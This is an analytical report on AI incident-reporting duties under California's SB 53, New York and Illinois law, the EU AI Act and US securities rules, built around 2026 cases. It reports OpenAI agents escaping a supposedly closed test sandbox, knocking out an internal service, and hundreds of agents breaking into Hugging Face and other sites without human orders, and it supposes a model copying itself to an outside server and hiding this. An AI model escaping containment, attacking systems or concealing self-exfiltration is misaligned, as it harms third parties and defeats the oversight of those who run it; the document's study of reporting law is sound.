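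Published readings of SB 53 differ on its exclusion for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, and their reading is more convincing. The exclusion covers a test designed to elicit "this behavior", which in that sentence means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI's test was meant to measure skill at cyberattacks in a closed environment. If the exclusion covered every evaluation, developers could omit from their reports almost anything a model did before its release, and the form's question about internal use would be much less useful.

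The last question, whether the breach demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the most difficult. Arnold and Llerena doubt that it did. They say that better hacking ability raises the possible consequences of what an agent does, but so do most improvements in capability, and that an incident with little financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. However, the breach only has to *demonstrate* a higher risk, so the small amount of damage does not settle the question. Around 700 agents joined an attack that no human had ordered on a real company, and the laws list both unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of control as routes to catastrophe. But "materially increased" has no stated baseline, and a company's lawyers could defend either answer in good faith.

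California's officials took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its findings. A spokesperson later said that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it doesn't fully address the concern that the company's own models had carried out the attack.

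Most of the criticism has been that the law is too weak, not that OpenAI broke it. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who would have to bring any case, has announced an investigation into the breach.

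A duty to report would have made little difference to the timing, since OpenAI published its role well before either state deadline. It might have mattered more in the Medicare case, where OpenAI waited at least four weeks after recording the intrusion. But that intrusion injured nobody either, and even if it had qualified for reporting, the report would have gone to a California office with no duty to pass it on to the Australian government.

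Arnold and Llerena argue that the deception category shows a wider problem with the present laws. Officials need an incident report to find out whether an event involved deception or points to a greater danger, but developers have no duty to send one until they have answered those questions themselves. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that show a failure of safety or security. This trigger would be broader and easier to apply at an early stage, but "unexpected" would need a careful definition because researchers see unexpected results fairly often when they test a new model.

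### Would stolen weights count?

Suppose that intruders copy the weights of a developer's most capable unreleased model and no one has yet come to harm. The category written for weights does not apply, because it requires death or bodily injury. The catastrophe category does not apply either, because it covers only incidents in which the model itself does something dangerous, and here the intruders copied the files. The laws do count intangible property, and the weights might well be worth more than $1 billion, but it is doubtful that the developer has suffered a "loss" of property when it still has its own copy, and the laws expressly disregard any fall in the value of its shares.

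The answer would therefore usually be no. It might be yes if the model had copied itself to an outside server and hidden this from its developer, because the deception category requires no injury.

The gap also weakens the 24-hour rule, which applies when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the thieves threatened to use the model against a hospital network, these laws would not clearly require the developer to alert the authorities, because on a literal reading the theft is not yet a critical safety incident. A sensible company would alert them anyway, but this seems to be exactly the sort of emergency the rule exists for.

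The whistleblower section of California's SB 53 uses a broader definition, which includes theft of weights that results in damage to or loss of property. That definition helps determine which employees are protected, but it creates no duty to report. Arnold and Llerena argue that model theft should be reportable even when it has caused no harm. Theft is the clearest case for changing the reporting definition, because a developer cannot take back stolen weights and a warning is most useful before anyone has used them.

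### Pressure to change California's law

OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the breach (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Newsom signed two bills on auditing. One sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and the other creates a register of auditors by 2029 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). Later that month, he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revive parts of the vetoed bill (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Auditors could eventually check whether a company had overlooked a reportable incident, but they could not expand the statute's definition of one.

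### What the federal government asks for

No federal statute deals specifically with dangerous incidents at frontier developers (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Other laws can apply, depending on an incident's effects. Every state requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information, some industries have their own federal rules, and publicly traded companies must disclose material cybersecurity incidents to investors. The Federal Trade Commission can also pursue a company that misleads consumers about safety. But a developer that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public if no data leak, investor loss or consumer harm follows. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would change this.

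The White House's October demand for immediate disclosure matters politically because frontier developers want federal contracts and goodwill, but it is not a legal duty. Fining developers who ignore it would require an act of Congress or an agency using its existing powers. The process that defence official Emil Michael is in charge of designing would also have to settle which incidents count and who receives the report.

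The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is more precise but voluntary. It defines an agent's significant, uninstructed breach of its operator's limits as a control incident, even if nobody is injured and nobody can show that the agent meant to deceive. The Hugging Face breach and the Medicare intrusion both plainly fit. The guidance also covers near misses, and the early signs that an OpenAI team saw in May would be at least a near miss and quite possibly a control incident. A developer that adopted these definitions internally still would not have to report such events to anyone outside.

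California's is the only one of these AI-specific duties now in force, and the October demand has not changed that. In January, the 72-hour rules in New York and Illinois will change the reporting deadline, but not the kinds of incident developers must report.

State law gives federal standards one way to acquire legal force without a new act of Congress. Offices in California and New York may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's own reporting rules if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent or stricter. Illinois has a similar provision, which also requires the federal standard to include independent audits. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead, but it breaks state law if it fails to meet that standard, even if the federal document is only guidance. Michael's process could qualify if it set a firm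 deadline of 72 hours or less and defined reportable incidents at least as broadly as the states do.

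## What must be reported under European law, and by when?

European law has required developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents since August 2025, five months before California's requirement took effect. The legislation does not specify a number of days. The deadlines people quote come from a voluntary code of practice, which also lists a kind of event the legislation does not mention. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to European regulators, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to.

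### Article 55 and the voluntary code

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. According to Kodama and Chen, it applies to every frontier developer that has used at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless regulators grant a waiver. The threshold in the American state laws is ten times that. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, the developer must track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". Reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and sometimes to national authorities.

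Article 55 prohibits "undue" delay but sets no specific time limit. A company that investigates for four weeks before it tells anyone, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case, could therefore argue that it needed the time.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets a reporting deadline for each kind of harm. The table compares these deadlines with those in Article 73, a separate rule for "high-risk" AI systems.

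| What the AI led to | Code of Practice (general-purpose models) | Article 73 (high-risk systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | No separate category |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

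Under the code, the time limit starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A developer that reasonably suspects its model caused a death, for example, must report within the ten days, even without proof. This standard is closer to New York's "reasonable belief" than to California's "discovery", but the code allows more time than New York does. In the earlier example, where a hospital reports an injured patient on 1 March, the code's deadline would be 16 March, compared with 4 March in New York and possibly 4 April in California.

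Companies have twice as long to report a death as a cybersecurity breach. This is perhaps because an intruder or a failing power grid can go on doing damage, which makes an early warning more useful. The code has no equivalent of the American 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life, but a company that waited ten days in such a case would struggle to show that it had reported without undue delay.

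The first report must cover seven items:

- the dates of the incident
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the evidence of the model's involvement
- the company's response
- any action the company recommends to the authorities

The company must record what it does not yet know. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report adds a root-cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring, which can include near misses.

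These rules require developers to update their reports, whereas the American laws only allow them to. If a developer halted a training run because of a serious incident, the halt would belong in the report as part of the developer's response. A purely precautionary pause would not appear, because there would be no incident to report.

One weakness is that the final deadline depends on when the incident ends, so a company whose incident remained open for a year would have to file about 13 updates but no final report. Act legal also points out that the Commission's reporting template has no field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final, which will make it harder for officials to follow a case.

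### What signing the code changes

A developer has the same duty under Article 55 whether or not it signs the code, but signing gives it a recognised way to show that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter, but Meta has not. According to Kodama and Chen, a company that does not sign must show that it complies by other adequate means, such as comparing its own measures with the code's, and may receive more requests for information.

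Meta therefore has no five-day deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach, but if it took three weeks, it would have to explain why that was not undue delay. A signatory that missed the five-day deadline would probably not break the Act automatically, since the code is voluntary, but regulators could hold the delay against it because it had accepted the deadline as reasonable.

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, that would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation under the American state laws.

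### The separate rule for high-risk systems

Article 73 applies to AI systems with sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or guiding medical treatment. Their providers will report serious incidents to national authorities, not the AI Office. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, and the provider may file an incomplete report first. The provider must also tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause.

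This regime was due to begin in August 2026. TechStory reports that a provisional agreement of 7 May 2026, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, moved several high-risk deadlines to late 2027 and 2028, depending on the type of system, but did not delay the rules for general-purpose models. In practice, model developers already report under Article 55, but providers of high-risk systems do not yet report under Article 73. Both articles could eventually apply to one event. If a hospital's diagnostic software injured a patient because of a fault in the general-purpose model underneath it, the software's provider would report under Article 73 and the model's developer under Article 55.

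### Was the Hugging Face breach a serious incident?

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). The law firm adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

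Cybersecurity breaches are not on the list. Fischer and Presta set out the argument that OpenAI therefore had nothing to report, because its agents killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. However, the Commission has stated in guidelines that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. Those guidelines are not binding, and a court could decide that the Commission had added a fifth category that the legislators left out.

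The two positions can be reconciled, because a breach can lead to one of the listed results. Breaking into a company's servers could count as serious harm to property if the repairs were expensive enough. If the intruder took personal data, the breach might also infringe data-protection law, which protects a fundamental right in the EU. On this reading, the guidelines are correct about many breaches but can't make every breach reportable. Whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable then depends on how much damage the agents did. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was, but that future incidents may not be.

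If the attack was reportable, the code's deadline was tight but achievable. OpenAI's investigators linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, so the first report would have been due within five days, by 25 July.

A second objection is that the Act may not cover the breach at all, because it exempts research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but that it is unclear how it applies to a model that escapes a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI had attributed the attack chiefly to an internal research model it never released, and that Article 55's duties begin only once a model is on the market.

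There are two answers to this. First, European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that another of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe, so OpenAI had reporting duties for at least that model. Second, legislators exempt laboratory work because it normally affects nobody outside the laboratory, and that reason no longer applies once agents are inside another company's servers. The first answer seems stronger because it doesn't require a court to read an exception into the text, but it would not help with an incident that involved only unreleased models.

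California's SB 53 covers unreleased models but requires reports of very few events, whereas the European code covers serious cybersecurity breaches and stolen weights but may not apply until a model is on sale. If thieves copied an unreleased model's weights, the developer would usually have nothing to report in California unless someone was injured, and in Europe its lawyers could argue that the AI Act did not yet apply. Act legal describes the code's commitments as covering a model's entire life cycle, which would include the theft, but the code is voluntary and cannot extend the AI Act's scope.

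### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach, but its record on less serious events is harder to establish. On 7 September, three days after outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over the German wiki, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Yet on 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* listed the wiki among the incidents OpenAI had not reported. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI filed its report only after the story broke, but the Commission has not said when the report arrived.

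Euractiv's main story concerned RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers said OpenAI agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI might be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly.

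By contrast, Hennis thinks the wiki filing went beyond what the Act required. A dormant website full of agents' messages is hard to fit into any of the four categories. He notes that signatories to the code recognise that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which makes it easier to file in doubtful cases. Together, the wiki and RubyGems cases suggest that OpenAI has no settled view of where the reporting threshold lies, and the Commission has not set a binding one.

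Judging each event separately is also a problem. Agents misused the wiki and allegedly targeted RubyGems in the spring, and attacked Hugging Face in July. If regulators had known about the first two events, they might have asked OpenAI about its containment before the third. Gomez and colleagues compared SB 53 and the EU Act and found no mechanism for combining related incidents that individually fall below the threshold, and no duty to report near misses (cited in Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

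### The AI Office's investigation

The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacking incidents by 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began. In late August it sent its first information requests under the Act to more than 30 companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic over its models' entry into outside organisations. According to Constantin's summary in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, named neither company but said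 the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office considered OpenAI's disclosure of the breach insufficient. Constantin refers more narrowly to the documents that the companies volunteered. The difference matters because a deficient incident report could itself violate Article 55, whereas insufficient voluntary documents show only that officials wanted to know more. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta wrote that it was still unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach, and they mentioned no finding or fine.

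The AI Office can act without settling that question. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can fine a company for ignoring an information request or giving incomplete or misleading answers, and that if the answers are not enough, it can evaluate the model directly, with access to source code if necessary. These powers may be more useful than the reporting duty in the near term. But officials can only ask about incidents they have heard of, and outside researchers revealed both the wiki and RubyGems incidents.

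Article 55 requires the developer to identify victims to the AI Office but not to warn them, and it does not require the developer or the Commission to publish the report. Other European laws may require notice, such as the data-protection rules when a breach exposes personal data.

### How rare such duties are

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. The three American states have since joined them, and few other jurisdictions seem close to requiring reports.

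Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. They looked for provisions in four areas, including incident reporting, and recorded a confirmed absence where they found none. Sixteen jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas. Eleven have provisions in all four, but only five have more than one in each.

Even these counts probably overstate developers' duties. Across all four areas, only 22% of the provisions found are in binding law. Reporting duties mostly come from older regimes and fall on organisations that use AI, such as online platforms and supervised firms. Under rules like these, a bank might have to tell its supervisor that an AI agent had disrupted its payments, while the developer of the underlying model would not have to report it to anyone, even though only the developer could say whether the same model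 had caused similar disruption elsewhere.

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, reached a similar result with a different sample and method. They assessed public evidence of how well 24 countries were prepared for the risks of frontier AI and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

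## When must investors be told?

A developer whose shares trade on an American stock exchange has four business days to tell investors about a material breach of its own computer systems. Securities law sets no similar deadline for a control incident that harms someone else, or for a safety pause. The company may still have to disclose these events if silence would make another of its statements misleading, or if it is selling shares at the time. Otherwise it can often stay silent, even about facts that investors would want to know.

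These rules now apply to more developers than they did a year ago. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have been listed for many years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026. Anthropic followed on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

### What makes a fact material

The US Supreme Court set the test for materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). National Industries had bought a large stake in TSC and wanted to acquire the whole business. A TSC shareholder complained that the two companies had asked for shareholders' votes without fully explaining how much control National already had. The Court ruled that a fact is material if it would, with "substantial likelihood", matter to a reasonable shareholder deciding how to vote, meaning that it would significantly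 alter the "total mix" of information available. The lower court had required only that a reasonable shareholder *might* consider the fact important. The justices feared that a lower standard than theirs would lead companies to "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

The total mix of information includes what investors already know from other sources. If newspapers have described an incident in full, a company filing that repeats the story probably adds nothing material. The filing might be material if it also revealed that the same agents had entered a second company's systems.

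*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) addressed when an event that may never happen is material. Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks when it was, and shareholders who sold before the merger became public sued. The Supreme Court held that materiality depends on both the probability of the event and its likely magnitude for the company. It rejected Basic's argument that talks were not material until the two sides had agreed on the main terms. An unlikely event can therefore be material if it would be big enough. For a frontier developer, a 5% chance that intruders have copied its best model's weights could matter more than the certainty of a two-hour outage.

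### Silence and half-truths

A company does not always have a duty to disclose a material fact. The Court wrote in *Basic* that silence, "absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading". Basic was sued because it had denied the merger talks, and the justices noted that "no comment" would have counted as silence.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors sued a company whose subsidiary stored a type of heavy fuel oil, because an international rule was about to restrict the oil's use in shipping and the company hadn't discussed this in its filings. They argued that it should have, since the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates American securities markets, requires companies to describe known trends that are likely to affect their results. The Supreme Court held unanimously that Rule 10b-5(b), the part of the main anti-fraud rule that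 covers misleading statements, lets investors sue over half-truths, meaning statements that mislead because of what they leave out, but not over pure omissions. The Court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert. The SEC can still penalise a company for omitting something that its rules require.

Warnings about risk can also be half-truths. In 2018, Google discovered a software fault that had exposed private data from its social network, Google+. Alphabet then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed, and the public learned of the fault from The Wall Street Journal in October. In 2021, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, ruled that a warning about what "could" happen may mislead investors if the event has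 already happened. The same court reached a similar conclusion about Facebook in 2023. Facebook already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused its users' data when it warned that such misuse could harm its business. The Supreme Court heard argument in the Facebook case but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding it.

Both rulings allowed the lawsuits to proceed without deciding whether the company had deceived anyone. Other courts have been more sceptical. In *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), the Sixth Circuit reasoned that risk factors are about the future and that readers would not take them to describe the present.

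In California, then, a listed developer takes a legal risk if it keeps warning that its agents "could" enter other companies' systems after learning that one has. It should reconsider the warning in its next quarterly report, which might be three months away, but it does not have to announce the incident the same day. An awkward side effect of the rulings is that the more a company says about safety, the more statements it has to keep accurate.

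### From private company to listed company

A company's duties change sharply as it goes public, and Anthropic passed through every stage in 2026.

| Stage | Anthropic's dates | Main duty to investors |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Before the offering | Not to mislead anyone who buys or sells its securities |
| Selling shares to the public | Public filing on 26 October; shares priced on 18 November | To include every fact that SEC rules require, and to keep the account accurate until the sale |
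| Listed | From 19 November | To file annual and quarterly reports, and reports on certain events within days |

A private developer does not file regular reports with the SEC. OpenAI had not listed its shares when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so the four-day rule did not apply to it. It was still illegal for OpenAI to lie to investors in a private funding round. Large investors can also bargain for information, but what they obtain stays private.

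A company that wants to sell shares to the public files a registration statement, usually Form S-1 for first-time sellers. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft. The final version carries the strictest liability. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if that version omits a material fact that the rules required, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The Supreme Court cited this section in *Macquarie* as an example of a law that does cover pure omissions.

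A public share sale creates a deadline for disclosure. The cover page of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, states that nobody may sell the shares until the registration statement takes effect. If a developer discovered a material incident the week before it took effect, the developer would have to amend the document or postpone the sale. No AI law gives a company such a strong reason to disclose quickly, but that reason lasts only until the offering ends.

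### What Anthropic told investors

Risk factors filled 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's original S-1, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The section was about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when it went public (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

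Some of the warnings were unusual for a share offering. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company on "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also warned that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", that its models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safeguards in place, and that a serious incident at another developer could hurt it.

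Anthropic's own models had acted outside their limits several times before the S-1 became public, but Anthropic had already disclosed those cases between July and October. The cases were part of the total mix of information available to investors, so an investor relying on the Alphabet and Facebook rulings would find it hard to argue that the S-1 was misleading because it used the word "could".

The amendments added information that investors could not get elsewhere. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the early November version contained third-quarter results and "new AI safety text". In the amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy for progress accelerated by AI. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations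 of current models. Investors had this information nine days before trading began. A listed company that crossed the same kind of threshold would have no specific form to file.

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objected that the filing had little to say about the risks to everyone else. That is a fair description, but a prospectus is meant to inform share buyers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also took the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and that most measures to pace AI development would have to apply across the industry.

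About a month later, Anthropic did slow down on its own, at least briefly. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the next model. (Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of a training run.) He said that no incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Pretraining had been due to start in November (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), so the company may have decided on the delay shortly before or shortly after it listed. Press reports don't date the decision, and nothing suggests that Anthropic withheld a settled plan from buyers. The date would matter legally, though, because a company must consider whether its prospectus is complete without mentioning a pause only if it had already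 decided on the pause when it sold its shares.

### The four-day rule for cybersecurity incidents

A listed company must file Form 8-K with the SEC when certain events occur. These include bankruptcy, the departure of a chief executive and, since 2023, material cybersecurity incidents (Item 1.05).

A company first decides whether it has had a "cybersecurity incident", which the SEC defines as an unauthorised occurrence on or through the company's information systems that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or of the information in them. An accident can qualify. The company must then decide, "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident, whether it is material. It may not put off a board meeting to gain time, for example. The four business days start only when the company concludes that the incident is material, as Morrison Foerster's *Communicating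 with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains.

Suppose a listed developer discovers on Monday 1 March 2027 that an intruder has copied the weights of its best-selling model. If it concludes on Friday 12 March that the theft is material, it must file by Thursday 18 March. The public would learn of the theft 17 days after the company did, and the company might struggle to justify spending 11 of those days on its own assessment. When the SEC adopted the rule, it observed that a company may know enough to judge materiality before it has all the facts if an incident affects its "crown jewels", and a frontier developer's crown jewels are surely its weights.

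The European code of practice would call for a confidential report on the same theft by 6 March. California would usually require no report unless somebody had been hurt. In this case, the public would learn more from a rule written for shareholders than from either AI regime.

The filing must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely impact on the company. The company does not have to reveal technical details that would hamper its response. If it does not yet know something the form requires, it must say so and file an amendment within four business days of finding out. The US Attorney General can delay a filing that would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

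### When the model is the attacker

Item 1.05 fits stolen weights well because the intruder has breached the company's own systems, but it is a poor fit for a control incident, such as a developer's agent breaking into another firm. That attack may well be an unauthorised occurrence "conducted through" the developer's systems, which meets the first half of the definition. But the incident must also jeopardise the developer's own systems or information, and here the agent has endangered the other firm's.

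If the victim is a listed company, it has clearly suffered a cybersecurity incident, and it must file a Form 8-K if the damage is material. The victim then has the duty to report, although it knows less about the cause than the developer does. It may be able to tell investors that an intruder took its data, but only the developer can explain that the intruder was one of the developer's own models during a test.

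A developer can also lose control of an agent inside its own network. OpenAI's agents, for example, knocked out one of the company's internal services before they reached Hugging Face. A listed company in that position could reasonably argue that the availability of its own systems was in jeopardy. It could also argue that the whole sequence was one incident, because the SEC's definition includes a series of related occurrences. The company would then consider lawsuits and damage to its reputation when it judged materiality, so the harm to outsiders would count indirectly. Its lawyers could reply that nobody had gained unauthorised access, since the agents belonged to the company and it had put them there. The SEC adopted the definition in 2023, mainly with hackers and accidental leaks in mind.

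### Attempts to repeal the rule

Five trade associations representing banks and other financial firms petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to abolish Item 1.05, according to a footnote in SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026). On 10 April 2026 they asked the SEC again to rescind the item, or else to narrow it considerably and add legal protection for forward-looking statements, as freewritings.law reports. ICBA (2026), which represents community banks and signed the letter, complains that the rules single out cybersecurity among all types of risk and burden small banks disproportionately. The groups also argue that filings help attackers.

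They have a more sympathetic audience at the SEC than in 2023. Both Republican-appointed commissioners at the time, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, opposed the rule. Republican appointees have since gained a majority, and Paul Atkins has become chair, according to LexBlog.

Even so, the rule remains in force. Merken and Scarcella described it as current law in September 2026, and the SEC does not appear to have proposed a change to Item 1.05 since then. However, the SEC (2026) has proposed letting companies file regular reports every six months instead of every three. An AI incident that triggers no Form 8-K may first appear in one of those reports, so investors could wait about three months longer to read about it.

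### Would a six-week pause be material?

Form 8-K has no item for a delay in training. A pause could still be material, which would affect what a company must disclose in a prospectus or regular report and whether its other statements have become misleading. The *Basic* test can help assess materiality, although courts weigh probability and magnitude using judgement rather than a formula.

The numbers in this example are invented. A listed developer is worth $1 trillion and earns a profit of $20 billion a year. It delays training its next model by six weeks. The new model would add $250 million of profit a week, so launching it six weeks late would cost $1.5 billion. A rival might also win over important customers in the meantime, which would permanently reduce the developer's value by $100 billion.

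| Illustrative assumptions | The company has time to spare | A rival is close behind | A test has revealed a serious fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the launch is six weeks late | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Chance of losing customers to a rival | 1% | 20% | 50% |
| Expected loss | $1.3 billion | $21.5 billion | $51.5 billion |
| Share of the company's value | 0.13% | 2.15% | 5.15% |

In the middle column, for instance, the expected loss is the $1.5 billion cost of a late launch plus 20% of $100 billion. The pause lasts six weeks in every column, yet the largest expected loss is about 40 times the smallest. Nearly all of the difference comes from the chance of losing customers, which is also the hardest number for a company to estimate.

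The company could probably treat the pause as immaterial in the left-hand column, but this would be unwise in the right-hand column, where investors would care at least as much about the fault as about the delay. No percentage threshold is enough to decide the cases in between. SEC staff guidance from 1999 accepts 5% as a starting point for judging errors in a company's accounts but warns against relying on it alone. The percentage also depends on what the cost is compared with. The $1.5 billion cost of a late launch is only 0.15% of this company's value, but it is 7.5% of its annual profit.

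The result also depends on the date. If the board were still debating the pause and thought it 30% likely, the expected loss in the middle column would be about $6.5 billion instead of $21.5 billion. The board's decision to pause would, by itself, more than triple the expected loss that day.

A pause can also be good news. If the extra safety work cuts the chance of a $300 billion disaster from 2% to 1%, it is worth $3 billion, more than the expected loss in the left-hand column. Even if the gains and losses roughly cancel out, a company should not assume that the pause is immaterial, since an investor may want to know about both.

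Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% at the opening of trading after it announced its delay, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reports that the offer price had valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and 7% of that is about $105 billion. The rise is weak evidence about how much the pause itself mattered to investors, because Amodei had announced several other things in the same essay, including proposals for regulation. He had also denied that an incident lay behind the delay, after a weekend of rumours about a breakthrough in defeating encryption, so some of the rise may have been relief. As Rojas points out, the delay did not affect the models Anthropic already sells, so it threatened no immediate revenue.

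### How many AI incidents appear in company filings?

Very few known AI incidents can be identified in listed companies' SEC filings. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (*Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*), Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) started with 1,389 incidents since 2019 from the AI Incident Database and could match 307 of them to 21 listed American companies. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and event-driven reports from the 12 months after the incident and recorded the most specific disclosure they found.

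| Most specific disclosure within 12 months | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A resulting lawsuit or investigation, without a specific account of the incident | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Only four incidents were specifically identifiable, or at most seven if the legal consequences are included. The general language matched both the technology and the type of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. For instance, a company might have warned about chatbots in general but not about the type of injury a chatbot had caused.

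The seven exceptions mostly involved large sums of money or formal legal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for winding down a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company. By contrast, none of the 57 incidents involving generative AI errors appeared in identifiable form.

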